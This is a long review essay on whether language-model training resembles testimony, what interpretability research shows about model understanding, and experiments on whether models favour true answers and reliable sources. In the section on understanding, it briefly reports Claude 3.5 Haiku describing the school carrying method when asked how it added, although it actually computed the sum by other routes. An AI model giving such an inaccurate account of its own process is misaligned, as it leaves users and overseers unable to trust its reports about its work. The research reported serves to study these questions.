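The investigator is also responsible for her report. If someone challenges a hearer who repeats it, the hearer can refer the challenger to her, which Hazlett counts as a mark of testimony. A model that cannot look up its sources can rarely refer a challenger to the right one, because training changes the same parameters for every document and keeps no record of which document taught the model what. Reynolds therefore expects models trained only on text to preserve the general patterns of a subject better than its quotations, reference numbers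 and lists of authors, which the models may make up.

A hearer can decide not to trust a speaker, but training adjusts a model's parameters whatever the text contains. This adjustment doesn't amount to believing the text. A model can get better at predicting what conspiracy theorists write without becoming more likely to give their answer to a plain question, much as a historian of propaganda can learn what propagandists say without believing it.

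Training is most like testimony in uptake, because its effects last. A model trained on enough reports about faulty wiring will later answer questions about it. Training is much less like testimony in how it handles doubt. If the investigator withdraws her report, a hearer who learns of this will drop the belief. If the corpus contains the withdrawal, the model gets better at predicting that text too, but training doesn't go back and undo the effect of the report. A withdrawal that comes after training doesn't change the parameters. A user can mention it in conversation, and the model may then change its answer, but Reynolds points out that in a chat without memory the correction lasts only until the conversation ends.

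A source can lack one feature of ordinary testimony and still count as testimony. Someone who reads an unsigned encyclopedia article has nobody to blame for its mistakes, but most philosophers would still say that she learns from testimony. Training, however, lacks most of these features, including the reader's sensitivity to reasons for doubt. A report that a user pastes into a conversation is much closer to ordinary telling, since the user can also give the model reasons to doubt it.

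### Inheriting what testimony has produced

Reynolds denies that a model trained on text is a speaker or has the standing of a hearer. He thinks that what it inherits from human testimony can still support its claims, but only if people corrected the text by checking it against the facts and the effects of those corrections survive training. A model trained on propaganda also inherits a well-developed body of writing, but the writers adjusted that writing to please an audience or a party rather than to match the facts.

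Fire investigators used to take fine cracks in window glass as a sign of arson, until tests showed they were wrong. A model trained only on their old manuals would inherit the mistake, while one trained on manuals written after the tests would inherit the correction, even though nobody had corrected the model itself. Developers can also train a model on tasks where a program checks its answers against an independent standard. But this checking stops when training stops, so a model that learned arithmetic this way still can't tell whether today's sales figure is right.

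Reynolds concedes that a simpler theory might predict a model's successes and failures equally well. On this theory, a model does well when it has the information a question needs and badly when it doesn't, however it got that information. Both theories predict, for example, that access to medical guidelines will help a model with standard recommendations but not with questions that depend on measuring a particular patient. Reynolds proposes to decide between the theories by fixing both in advance and comparing their predictions for new combinations of tasks and sources. So far he has only used simulated data to check that the comparison would work.

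The simpler theory is probably enough for someone who already knows which texts are accurate. Anyone else has to ask how people checked the texts, because propaganda about a subject can be as plentiful as measurements of it.

### Transmitting what others have justified

Angjelin Hila's view in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* makes training look more like testimony. Hila starts from two standards of justification. Under Alvin Goldman's reliabilism, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer can't give reasons. The stricter standard requires the believer to have access to the reasons. An engineer can rely on Pythagoras's theorem without following a proof, but only because other people have followed one.

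Hila thinks that models increasingly meet the reliabilist standard but don't meet the stricter one at all, so they can only transmit what people have justified. Hila worries that people who get correct answers so easily will stop working out the reasons, and that society will then produce less of the knowledge that models depend on.

This account suits a model that repeats a textbook better than one that works something out. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes an experiment in which Nanda and colleagues trained a small model on sums whose answers wrap round at 113, as the hours on a clock wrap round at 12, so 55 + 71 gives 13. They never gave the model the rule. It soon got every training sum right but did badly on others. After about 10,000 passes through the training set, its accuracy on unseen sums rose to nearly 100%.

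The researchers examined the model's parameters and found that it treated each number as an angle and added two numbers by rotating round a circle. Nobody had transmitted this method to it. Hila could reply that the model still can't give its reasons or evaluate them. That seems right, but Hila would then be defending only the claim that models lack access to justification, and giving up the claim that they merely transmit. The exception may also be narrow, because the model was tiny and learned from sums instead of prose.

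In *Beyond Epistemia*, Cabitza and Colombo (2026) question comparisons between people and models, responding to Quattrociocchi and colleagues, who compare human judgment with text generation stage by stage. In such comparisons, the person has instruments, archives and colleagues who catch mistakes, while the model is considered alone. Cabitza and Colombo think this setup produces much of the contrast that the comparison finds. They would instead judge the whole practice in which people prompt a model, check its text and act on it, and they attribute understanding and responsibility to that practice.

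This warning about the five features is fair, since a hearer often learns that a report is wrong only because someone else published a correction. But the practice needs limits. Reynolds observes that including everything around a model would credit it with the resources of all human science, so he counts only the checks that can still affect its output. Judging the whole practice also can't show whether a model sorted good sources from bad ones during training or its users did so afterwards.

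### What researchers have found inside models

Even if nobody tells a model anything in training, it might come to grasp how the things in its text are connected. Beckmann and Queloz argue that some models do something very like this. Their evidence comes from mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers examine the internal activity that leads to a model's answers. They take understanding to be a matter of seeing connections, and they distinguish three levels of it:

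1. Conceptual understanding connects different descriptions of the same thing.
2. State-of-the-world understanding connects things as the facts connect them, and keeps track when the facts change.
3. Principled understanding connects many facts through a rule that also covers new cases.

As evidence of conceptual understanding, they cite a pattern of activity that researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet, a model made by Anthropic. The pattern appears when a picture or a text in any of several languages refers to the Golden Gate Bridge, and it reaches full strength only then. When the researchers forced the pattern to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge. The pattern therefore helps produce the model's answers and doesn't merely accompany them.

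An example cited for state-of-the-world understanding is a model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The model never saw a board or the rules, but it made legal moves even in games with an opening left out of its training. The researchers could infer what was on each square from the model's internal activity with few errors. When they altered its internal record of a disc, it chose moves that were legal only on the altered board.

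No list of moves described the board, so the model had recovered something its text left unstated, as Chi's pupils did when they worked out what the wall in the heart is for. But the moves in Othello completely determine the position, whereas conflicting reports don't determine how a house burned down.

The sums that wrap round at 113 are the main evidence for principled understanding. Feucht and colleagues (2026) have since found a general method of addition in Llama-3.1-8B, a model trained on ordinary text. To name the month eight months after June, the model treats June as 6, adds 8 and converts 14 into February. It adds with the same 28 artificial neurons it uses for plain sums. This looks like the fourth ability on Hills's list, drawing the right conclusion in a similar case.

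Arithmetic and board games reveal little about whether a model can explain why something happened, but a medical case is more relevant. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the symptoms of a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and asked which other symptom to check for. It suggested visual disturbances, which are a sign of preeclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy condition that raises blood pressure. The model's internal activity went from the symptoms to a representation of preeclampsia and from there to the answer. When the researchers suppressed that representation, the model asked about loss of appetite instead, which fits a disorder of the bile ducts.

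So the model didn't simply match words in the question to words in the answer. But this was a single case, and the model could have learned to associate preeclampsia with visual disturbances from medical texts that list the two together. The boy whose father blamed the wiring also links wiring to fire. To show that the model grasps how the disease affects sight, researchers would have to find the steps in between or test it on a case where those steps matter.

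### Understanding without a single seat

Beckmann and Queloz's later paper, *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, rejects the assumption that a model must have one central state that produces all the abilities that go with understanding. The assumption mostly holds for people. Someone who can explain how to add can usually add, and will normally use the method they describe. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by two routes at once. One puts the answer near 92 and the other works out that it ends in 5, which together give 95. When a user asks how it got the answer, it instead describes the school method of carrying the one.

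The gap between explaining a concept and applying it can be wider than this. Mancoridis and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, what an ABAB rhyme scheme is, and it correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme. It then completed such a poem by pairing "out" with "soft". When asked whether those two words rhyme, it correctly said no.

A model can also have several separate parts that produce the same ability. Chen and colleagues searched GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, twenty times for a small part of the network that could do a particular task alone, and found several with little overlap. Beckmann and Queloz compare a model to a jury whose members change every day and leave notes for their replacements. No juror follows the whole case, but the jury may still reach a sound verdict.

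On this account, a model understands what it is doing in a particular case if the case correctly activates parts of the network that reflect the subject's structure accurately enough for the task, and those parts control its answer. The parts can consist of several rough methods that are accurate only when combined.

Beckmann and Queloz's new account doesn't accept every trick that works, although it may seem too lenient because teachers usually conclude that a pupil who relies on tricks doesn't understand. It excludes a model that sorted film reviews into favourable and unfavourable partly by the actors' names, because the model's answers often changed when researchers swapped the names. Beckmann and Queloz were more cautious in 2025, when they argued that models mix good methods with shortcuts and so don't deserve the trust that people earn by looking for unifying principles. The new account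 will be harder to apply to the largest models, since most of the evidence comes from smaller ones and nobody can yet trace everything a large model does.

Because a model has no single seat of understanding, researchers have to test each ability on Hills's list separately. When a pupil explains the circulation of the blood in her own words, her teacher can reasonably expect her to handle a new case. A model's explanation is much weaker evidence that it can handle one, and a model that fails to explain something may still be able to use it.

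### What follows for pessimism

The pessimists' arguments concern what one person can give another by telling. If training isn't testimony, these arguments don't rule out understanding in models, and a model that understood something wouldn't be a counterexample to pessimism. Pessimists have always accepted that people come to understand things by working on them, and a model that finds a method of addition nobody described is doing something closer to that than to accepting a statement. Optimists couldn't cite the model as an example either, because nobody would have told it anything.

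If training is testimony, pessimists will ask who does the work they demand of the hearer. In the experiment with the sums, the training procedure, not the people who prepared the examples, produced the method by repeatedly adjusting the parameters. It did so only when the researchers added a penalty for large parameters, which favours compact methods over long lists of memorised answers. The finished model then applied the method to new sums. A pupil who works out why a proof holds does all of this herself. A pessimist could object that nothing in the experiment saw a connection. But a pupil doesn't direct the changes in her brain when a proof starts to make sense, and her teacher judges her by what she can do afterwards.

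Every sum in the training set was correct. If they had all followed the same false rule, the same training procedure would presumably have produced a compact method for computing the wrong answers.

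## Models trained on correct and incorrect answers to the same questions

If the corpus had contained both correct sums and sums that followed a consistent false rule, a model could have learned either method. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested which answers small language models come to favour in that situation. The paper is a single-author preprint, and even its largest models are far smaller than commercial ones. Its current version withdraws three claims from the first because better controls didn't support them.

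### Copying frequencies and favouring the truth

Krestnikov generated 5,000 mathematical problems of four kinds: multi-step arithmetic, factoring, solving equations and differentiation. Each corpus contains every problem twice, once with a correct step-by-step solution and once with a wrong one. For example, one problem is to simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x, and the correct answer is 2x + 15. In the corpus with scattered errors, the wrong solution contains a random slip and might end in 2x + 11. In the corpus with coherent errors, every wrong solution to problems of one kind follows the same false rule. One such rule multiplies only the first term in the bracket, which gives 2x + 5.

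Researchers usually test whether a model favours the truth by comparing the probabilities it gives to the correct answer and to one wrong answer. This test is misleading when errors lead to many different wrong answers. Suppose a question has ten equally likely wrong answers, and a model has learned only that half of all solutions are wrong. It gives 50% probability to the correct answer and 5% to each wrong one. The correct answer comes out ahead in every comparison, although the model doesn't favour correct solutions over wrong ones.

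Krestnikov instead compares the correct answer with all the wrong ones together:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + P(wrong₁) + P(wrong₂) + … + P(wrongₙ))

For a model that only copies frequencies, the correct answer's share is 50 / (50 + 10 × 5), or 50%. The share is still 50% if the model has memorised the one wrong answer in the corpus and gives it the other half. A share reliably above 50% therefore means that the model favours the correct answer more than its frequency warrants. We can calculate this share because the program that made the errors can list every wrong answer it might have produced, on average 12 per problem.

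The table gives averages over four training runs for each size of model. The shares come from problems in the training corpus.

| Parameters in the model | Share on the correct answer, scattered errors | Pairwise test, scattered errors | Share on the correct answer, one false rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 71.7% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 84.1% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 89.2% | 46.4% |
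| 86 million | 59.0% | 87.4% | 48.8% |

The pairwise test suggests a strong preference for the truth at every size. The share shows a preference only in the largest model, where it is 9 points above 50%, compared with 37 points for the pairwise test. A second corpus, in which each problem appeared with either a correct or a wrong solution, gave 59.4% at the same size, and the preference on that corpus was already present at 12 million parameters.

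The smaller models' low shares don't mean that they favoured errors, because small models also give probability to answers that never occurred in training. Krestnikov checked this by training models on similar problems with only correct solutions, where the share should be close to 100%. The share was 99.7% at 86 million parameters and 64.1% at 3.5 million. A shortfall as large as the smaller model's could hide a small preference for the truth.

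When the false solutions followed one false rule, the models gave the correct solution more probability in 43.5% to 48.8% of pairs. The share was slightly below 50% because the false solutions were a little shorter, and a model gives shorter texts more probability. Among problems whose two solutions had the same length, it was 46.7% to 49.3%. The models therefore treated the false rule much as they treated the true one. When there were four false solutions to every correct one, the smallest models gave the false solution more probability in 90% of pairs. The pairwise test is fair here because each problem has only one wrong answer.

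### Why compression remains unproven

Krestnikov started from the idea that training rewards compression. A program that predicts a text well can also store it in less space, and correct solutions take little space to store because they follow from a few rules. A model has to memorise scattered errors one at a time, but a single false rule takes up no more space than the true one. If compression explains the preference for correct answers, the correct answer's share should rise as the errors become harder to describe, but two experiments designed to show this rise did not.

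In the first, each kind of problem had several false rules, and the program picked one at random for each problem. Going from one false rule to two raised the pairwise test result from 47% to 79%, which the first version of the paper presented as its main evidence for compression. But the share of probability on the correct answer barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%. With ten rules, the pairwise result reached 90% while the share fell to 38.7%. The pairwise result rose only because the models divided the same probability among more wrong answers.

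The second experiment used one false rule at a time and varied how much the model had to memorise. The rule did the first multiplication in a problem correctly, then added a number from a fixed table of 1, 4, 16 or 64 entries. One of the numbers being multiplied determined which entry to use. For the model with 86 million parameters, the shares for the correct answers were 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3%, so a rule with more to memorise did not shift more probability to the correct answers.

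The rule with a single entry is also the exception to the main finding. It always adds the same number to the first product, so it is as coherent as a false rule can be. Yet the correct answer's share was above 50% at all four sizes, between 55.6% and 63.0%. Krestnikov reports this but cannot explain it. Perhaps the rule was harder to learn because the model had to calculate wrongly in one step and correctly in the rest, but nothing he measured shows this.

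Krestnikov's results also suggest that models are less likely to favor a coherent error when something else in the text conflicts with it. When he added checks to the problems that tied the false rule to other areas of mathematics, the models gave the correct solution the higher probability in 60% to 71% of pairs, compared with about half without the checks. He measured this only with the pairwise test. Chi's pupils, who explained a textbook to themselves, also gave up mistakes when a later sentence conflicted with them.

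### Larger models and errors with a pattern

Five larger models, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, answered problems that were not in their training corpus. The correct answer's share was 54.5% to 56.8% against scattered errors and 49.3% to 50.7% against one false rule. The contrast therefore doesn't depend on the very small size of the first models or on testing them with problems they had already seen.

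Krestnikov then gave the errors a pattern that a model could learn. Each wrong answer was off by one of ten amounts, and the last digit of a number in the problem determined which. He compared the correct answer with the same 17 or so possible wrong answers as before. The share fell to between 43.1% and 44.7%. In the model with 474 million parameters, it went from about 5 points above 50% to about 7 below.

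The share rose again with harder patterns. It was close to 50% when the amount depended on the last digits of two or three numbers. When the amount depended on every number in the problem, no model learned the pattern, and the share was between 53% and 56%, as with random errors. Both kinds of error are equally false, but they differ in whether the model can predict them from the problem.

The model with 474 million parameters still favoured the correct answer over the wrong answer that the pattern called for, giving it 65% of the probability when only those two were compared. Together with the previous figure, this implies that the model gave roughly 43% of its probability to the correct answer, a quarter to the patterned error and a third to other wrong answers. A model that had learned the pattern perfectly would have split its probability evenly between the correct answer and the patterned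 error. This one seems to have learned the pattern only in part, and may also have become less sure of the arithmetic. Krestnikov can't tell whether the correct answer's share fell because the model moved towards the errors or because it lost confidence, since he kept only the ratios between the probabilities and deleted the models. The two corpora also contained different problems, which might account for some of the gap.

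He also trained models on ordinary text from 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs. In half of the text, he replaced names and other details, either at random or by one consistent scheme in which every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". He then tested models of up to 86 million parameters on the original and altered versions of 2,000 new paragraphs. When the replacements were consistent, the models gave the original more probability in 46% to 49% of cases, so they did not favor the truth.

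The random replacements gave 70% to 72%, but this figure is uninformative because a model that merely copied frequencies would have scored close to 100%. Krestnikov tried to calculate the original's share of the probability for paragraphs with a single name, where he could list about 2,800 possible replacements. Even models trained on unaltered Wikipedia gave the original only 2% to 6%. Only the result about coherent errors therefore carries over to real text. He makes no claim about commercial models.

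### Weak players and a stronger model

A model that only copies frequencies can still give correct answers if it always chooses the most probable one. If the correct answer appears 50% of the time and ten different errors appear 5% of the time each, it would choose the correct answer. Krestnikov had his models write out solutions to 500 test problems in this way. At 86 million parameters, those trained on scattered errors solved 52.8% and those trained on a false rule solved 35.5%. None solved a multi-step arithmetic problem, so all the successes came from the other three kinds of problem. These results are better evidence of ability than the shares, since the models had to produce a whole solution, but the scattering of the errors may explain much of the success of the models trained on them.

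In earlier research, *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trained models of 50 million parameters on records of games from the chess website Lichess. The models saw only the moves and results, without the rules or a picture of the board. One model learned from players rated up to 1000, a weak standard, another from players rated up to 1300, and a third from players rated up to 1500. The researchers then rated each model over 300 games against a chess program. The first two reached about 1500, well above the rating of any player whose games they had learned from.

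They did this only at a low "temperature", a setting that controls how often a model chooses something other than its most probable option. At a temperature near zero, the model almost always plays its most probable move. At the normal setting, it plays each move about as often as the players did, including blunders. Zhang and colleagues prove that a perfect copy of a mixture of players can't do better on average than the best of them.

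The low temperature works like a vote among players whose errors are scattered, since the good move can be the most popular one even when only a minority find it. Most of the improvement came from a few positions. The low temperature raised the chance of winning by only about 2 points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions, as one would expect if weak players play reasonably until they make a serious mistake.

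The comparison with voting applies only to about the first 15 moves of a game. After that, nearly every position is new, so no players have ever voted on it. The model has to treat a new position like others it has seen, and Zhang and colleagues found signs that it does, since its internal activity placed similar positions close together. The model must therefore have learned something more general than a list of popular moves.

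The third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, didn't play better than they did. Zhang and colleagues suggest that stronger players differ less in their choices, so there are fewer individual mistakes to cancel out. The moves in its corpus were less varied than those in the other two, though the researchers could measure this only for common positions. They add that their results don't show that a model can find solutions that no human expert could.

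### Specialists and facts that no source knows

In a follow-up, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replaced chess players with simulated writers. They invented a large network of facts about fictional people and places, so that the model, GPT-2, could not have seen them before. In one experiment, each of 100 writers was right about a random 20% of the facts and wrong about the rest in their own way. The model trained on their texts answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always chose the most probable answer. When it sampled answers at the normal temperature, its accuracy was near that of a single writer.

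A vote fails if the writers share a misconception. Abreu and colleagues argue that a model can still do better than its sources if people write more about what they know. In their second experiment, each writer knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, concentrated in particular subjects. With enough writers who mostly kept to their subjects, the model answered almost every question correctly. For two writers, the researchers prove that this requires the writer who is better on a question to be, on the whole, more likely to write about it. This condition would not hold for a rumour that people write about more the less they know. The experiment is a better test of specialisation than of shared misconceptions, because the researchers don't describe giving the writers the same wrong answers.

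The third experiment is the closest to a test of understanding, because its questions had answers that no writer knew. For example, one writer might know where a person was born, another might know who governs that town, and the model would have to say who governs the person's birthplace. In this respect the model was like D in Hardwig's chain of scientists, who infers a conclusion from two colleagues' findings. A one-billion-parameter model that could correctly state nearly all the single facts answered 34% of these questions correctly, compared with 20% for a method that relied on simple shortcuts. When the model could write down the intermediate step, it answered over 60% correctly. Abreu and colleagues left false statements out of this experiment, so it doesn't show whether a model could make such connections while also working out which facts were true.

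### Learning to tell true from false

In Krestnikov's corpora, the text around a wrong solution doesn't indicate that it is wrong. Real texts may be different, because a document with one error may well contain others. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, propose that this pattern can lead a model to track whether statements are true, because doing so improves its predictions.

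They trained a one-layer model on very simple texts. Each text gives a subject and an attribute, then a second subject and an attribute, such as "the capital of France, Paris; Churchill's nationality, British". Either both attributes are correct or both are random. Suppose that 80% of the texts are correct. A model that ignores the first half of a text can do no better than give "British" a probability of about 80%. A model that has learned France's capital can do better. If the text gives Paris as the capital, "British" is almost certain, but if it gives Rome, the second attribute is random too and "British" is very unlikely.

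When there are many possible attributes, the gain from keeping track is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Here p is the proportion of texts that are correct. The gain is measured in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The gain is 1 bit if half the texts are correct, 0.72 bits if 80% are, and 0.08 bits if 99% are.

Training went through two phases, even when 99% of the texts were correct. Within about 1,000 training steps the model had memorised nearly all the facts, and it gave the correct second attribute with almost complete confidence, even after a false statement. Its internal activity began to differ clearly between true and false statements only after about 7,500 steps, or roughly a million texts. Ravfogel and colleagues measured this with a linear classifier trained to tell the two apart. At about the same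 time, the model began to lower its confidence in the stored answer after a false statement.

The model does this by comparing the attribute it has memorised with the one in the text. If they match, the two signals largely cancel, and otherwise they add up to a larger signal. The network then rescales its activity to a fixed size. A true statement leaves less activity to shrink, so the model predicts the next attribute more confidently. The fully trained model learned to tell true statements from false ones even when 99.9% of the texts were correct, though it did so later. It did not learn this when all the texts were correct, so it apparently needed some false examples.

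Ravfogel and colleagues found the same two phases in small models with more layers, trained on simple English sentences about real people and places. They also tested Llama-3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model trained on ordinary text. The probability it assigned to a correct fact was about 4.5 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones. The researchers could distinguish true from false sentences by the model's internal activity with more than 95% accuracy. When they pushed that activity towards the "true" side, the probability of correct answers tended to rise even after false sentences.

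The researchers also checked whether large models go through the same phases, using versions of Pythia-6.9B saved at many points in its training. Memorising also came first in this model, but the phases overlapped. After 20,000 steps the model completed 66% of the facts correctly, and false context already had a visible effect on its confidence. Accuracy reached 88% by the end of training, and the effect of false context kept growing after memorising had slowed down. The researchers found no evidence that rescaling produces the separation in this model, and they present their mechanism as one possible route among several.

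The evidence that false statements cluster in real text is weaker. Ravfogel and colleagues used about 2,900 news articles in which annotators had marked whether each event certainly happened or certainly didn't. Two events from the same article were both marked as not having happened about twice as often as chance would predict. But an article can truthfully report that something didn't happen, so this is at most indirect evidence that false statements cluster.

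In the simple model, "true" means the answer the corpus usually gives, and false answers are random. The usual answer is a fair stand-in for the truth for most facts about capitals and nationalities, but not for the cause of the fire on the street where everyone repeats the rumour of arson. A model trained on what those neighbours wrote would memorise arson as the cause, and the investigator's correct report about the wiring would make it less confident in its predictions of the text that followed.

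## Experiments on whether models weigh the reliability of sources

A model trained on both neighbours' gossip and investigators' reports about a fire might still get the cause right if it learned more from the investigators. It might also have to choose between the two accounts later, when a user pastes both into the prompt, the text that the model responds to. Researchers test these skills in different ways because a model could learn more from reliable documents in training and still repeat claims from an unreliable web page in its prompt.

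### Tags for right and wrong definitions

Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, fine-tuned a model on statements from two invented sources, one always right and the other always wrong. They used the 2.8-billion-parameter version of Pythia, which had learned a good deal about famous people in pretraining. They picked 4,000 famous people, wrote six questions about each, and replaced most of the names with meaningless aliases. A question might be "What did xyz do?" and its answer "Queen".

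The text also contained definitions such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", meaning that xyz stands for Cleopatra. The string at the front was a tag that identified the source. The tags were random, so pretraining could not have taught the model what they meant. The experiment had three steps:

1. The model trained on definitions and on questions with answers, all as separate documents. Definitions with the reliable tag always fitted the answers. Definitions with the unreliable tag never did, so the text might define abc as Socrates while the answers placed abc in the United Kingdom.
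2. The model trained on new definitions only, with new aliases and new people. Some had the reliable tag and some the unreliable one. There were no questions, so the tags were the only clue to which definitions to rely on.
3. The researchers asked questions about the new aliases.

The model answered more accurately when the definition of an alias had the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call the difference small but statistically significant, and they show its size only in graphs. They ran the experiment 20 times with new tags, aliases and groupings of people, so the result doesn't depend on one particular set of them. The gap was wider when they asked directly for the name behind an alias, although the model got fewer of those questions right.

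The model learned to predict both kinds of definition equally well, but was more likely to use the ones with the reliable tag when it answered questions. Nothing in the second step rewarded this difference. The researchers call this implicit meta-learning, because the model had learned how to learn from each source without anyone training it to.

The effect became noticeable in models with a billion parameters and grew with size. Krasheninnikov and colleagues expected this, since a model can detect a wrong definition only if it has learned, for example, that Socrates didn't live in the United Kingdom. They also found the effect in other models and with questions about books and films. It appeared weakly in a tiny model that they trained from scratch on numbers, and results for T5, which has a different design, were mixed. The effect generally appeared only when the name came last in the definition.

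In the second step, the researchers also tried a third tag that the model had never seen. When asked for the name behind an alias, the model did better on definitions with this new tag than on those with the reliable tag. If it had learned to favour the reliable source, it should have done worse with an unknown one. The researchers can't explain this result, which didn't appear when they trained the model on all the text at once. It makes it hard to say that the model had come to trust the reliable source, as the model may mostly have learned to neglect the unreliable one.

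In another version, the tags did not always indicate correctly whether a definition was reliable. When each tag was right half the time, the model ignored the tags. When the good tag was right 95% of the time and the bad tag wrong 95% of the time, the model relied more on the good source's rare mistakes than on the bad source's rare correct definitions. It did this even though it had trained on answers that contradicted those mistakes, so it gave the source's record more weight than direct evidence about the case.

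Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest two explanations, and both could be true. One is that the first step leaves the parameters in a state where learning a definition with the reliable tag also improves the answers to related questions. They found some evidence for this by comparing the parameter changes that training on the definitions and on the questions would produce. The other is that the model stores the two sources' definitions differently and learns to use the ones from the reliable source. In the standard version of the experiment, a classifier could not predict from the model's internal activity which tag an alias had come with. So the model probably doesn't check where a claim came from when it answers, unlike a person who remembers reading something in an unreliable newspaper.

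### Two news outlets that disagree

The second experiment in *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) used sources that contradicted each other. The researchers invented 60 chatbots and fine-tuned OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on two descriptions of each, one from "TechNews" and one from "BusinessNews". For 40 of the chatbots, the text also included descriptions without a source, each matching one outlet's description. The researchers varied how often these matched TechNews, then asked the model what the other 20 chatbots did.

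| Unsourced descriptions that matched TechNews | Answers that matched TechNews |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

These figures are averages of five runs. When TechNews was right three times out of four, the model followed it almost every time, which is the best policy for someone who can give only one answer. If TechNews were also right about three-quarters of the other 20 chatbots, and BusinessNews about the rest, a model that followed TechNews 92% of the time would be right 0.92 × 0.75 + 0.08 × 0.25 = 71% of the time, compared with 50% for picking an outlet at random.

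The model only had to recall a description. Berglund and colleagues also tried asking a model to behave as the more reliable source described, but their early results were inconclusive. The recall experiment also doesn't show that GPT-3 learned more from TechNews, because the model may have learned both descriptions equally well and picked one when it answered.

Both experiments are early and used small, artificial datasets. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) suggests that the results arise because the model infers how reliable each source is, but it offers no new test of this explanation. Krasheninnikov and colleagues cite a related result by Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), who put a fixed string at the start of useful documents and found that a model then answered questions about them better. In that study, however, "useful" meant that the subject came up often, not that the documents were accurate.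 Krasheninnikov and colleagues say that researchers still need to look for the effect in the kind of text that real models train on.

### Bad sources in the prompt

A model that searches the web has to judge sources it may never have seen in training. In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) gave models documents about invented government agencies, crimes and natural disasters. GPT-4o had written the documents in the style of sources such as *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the *New York Times*, Reddit and a fan fiction site, and each came with a web address. The least reliable source consisted of rambling conspiracy theories with no author. The prompts warned models to disregard untrustworthy sources and included irrelevant documents as padding.

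Ahdritz and Kleiman set three tasks. In the first, only a bad source contained the answer, and the correct response was to say that it didn't know. In the second, a good and a bad source gave different figures for something such as an agency's budget. In the third, the model had to write a factual summary from a good and a bad source that contained different information, and a second model checked whether the summary included anything from the bad source. The table gives failure rates when the bad source was the anonymous conspiracy theories and the good source, in the tasks that had one, was *Britannica*.

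| Model | Answered from the bad source alone | Didn't give the good source's figure | Used the bad source in a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96% | 33% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 99% | 11% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47% | 3% | 8% |
| o4-mini | 100% | 3% | 27% |
| o3 | 100% | 2% | 42% |

The reasoning models Gemini, o4-mini and o3, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, almost always preferred *Britannica* when the sources disagreed. So o3 could use the difference in quality, but when nothing contradicted the conspiracy theories, it still included material from them in 42% of its summaries, much as readers absorb false facts from stories.

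All the models could identify the better sources when Ahdritz and Kleiman asked separately, so the problem wasn't their judgement of the sources. In one summary task, Gemini described fan fiction in its reasoning as creative writing and not a factual source, but still included a grant programme that appeared only in the fan fiction. Larger models in the Llama and Gemma families did little or no better than smaller ones.

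When the weaker source was Reddit, o3 used it in 61% to 87% of summaries, depending on which good source it was paired with. These failures are less serious than some others, because Ahdritz and Kleiman class Reddit as potentially trustworthy. The sources also differed more in style than real ones often do. In a version with real news articles, the researchers paired Reuters with unreliable sites and inserted conflicting trivia, such as the colour of a politician's shirt. Gemini failed 24% of the time, mostly by refusing to choose, compared with an average of 9% on the invented documents.

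*Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026), a later benchmark, found that bigger and newer models were better at telling true claims from false ones but no better at giving weight to reliable sources. In one version, the models rated each source before deciding how far to change their answers. Their ratings correlated at 0.41 with reference ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The size of the changes correlated at 0.46 with the models' own ratings but only 0.089 with the reference ratings, so misjudging the sources was a large part of the problem in this version. The two benchmarks are compatible if the sources in the SMeL Test were easier to judge, as an encyclopedia and a piece of fan fiction should be.

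### Hints from professors, dogs and liars

Other researchers state a source's reliability in the prompt, so the model doesn't have to work it out. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, gave three small reasoning models multiple-choice exam questions and added a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (C)". In other versions, the hint came from the user's friend or dog. The suggested answer could be right or wrong. They ran each version hundreds of times to see how often the model chose it.

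The experiment measured the change in the odds of the suggested answer, meaning the chance that the model chooses it divided by the chance that it doesn't. On average, the dog's opinion multiplied the odds by about 11 in Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 2B and by about 8 in Google's Gemma 4 E2B. For Qwen, this would raise an answer chosen half the time without a hint to about 92%. Qwen wrote in its reasoning, "I must trust the Dog's intuition." A professor's opinion had a larger effect, so the models did distinguish between sources.

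The researchers then described a predictor that is correct with probability *r* and otherwise picks one of the three wrong answers at random. If the suggested answer is right, the predictor names it with probability *r*. If it is wrong, the predictor names it with probability (1 − *r*)/3. By Bayes' rule, the suggestion should therefore multiply the odds by

*r* ÷ ((1 − *r*)/3) = 3*r*/(1 − *r*)

At 25%, which is no better than guessing, the correct factor is 1, so the suggestion should make no difference. The table compares the correct factors with the two models' average factors, converted from the logarithms that Guo and colleagues report.

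| Stated accuracy of the predictor | Correct factor | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 5.6 | 7.4 |
| 5% | 0.16 | 4.5 | 12.5 |
| 25% | 1 | 4.9 | 14.8 |
| 75% | 9 | 5.4 | 27 |
| 95% | 57 | 6.8 | 54 |

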